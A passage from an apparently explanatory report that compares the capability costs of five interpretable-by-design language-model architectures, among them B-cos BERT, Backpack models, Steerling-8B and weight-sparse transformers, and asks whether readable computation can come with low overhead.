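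### What the designs cost

The evidence on capability comes from comparisons of very different quality.

| Design | Compared with | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Masked fine-tuning of RoBERTa | The same model after ordinary fine-tuning | No average loss of accuracy, leaving out failed runs, but up to about twice the training |
| B-cos conversion of BERT | The same model after ordinary fine-tuning | About 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy |
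| Backpack model with 170 million parameters | GPT-2 with 124 million | About 37% more parameters for the same loss |
| Steerling-8B, base model | Six open models of similar size, most with more compute | About 11% lower average score |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Dense models of the same capability | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparisons because each compares versions of one model on one task, but those tasks are classification. The figure for Steerling-8B combines the effects of the concept module, the data, the amount of compute and the choice of diffusion. The trained mask requires diffusion, so any performance lost to diffusion is part of the mask's effect. The paired scaling experiments don't measure that loss because both models in each diffusion pair use diffusion. Labelling the data took comparatively little compute, since running a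 model with 0.6 billion parameters over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 2% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B.

The designs with lower overhead leave most of the network's intermediate steps unexplained. They either add an unexplained component of a familiar kind or make the output an exact sum whose terms come from an opaque calculation. Weight-sparse training is the only one of the five designs that makes the intermediate steps readable, and it has by far the highest overhead. Five designs whose overhead is measured in different ways are too few to establish a general trade-off, but they don't support the idea that a developer can already get a readable computation with no more overhead than a readable last layer.
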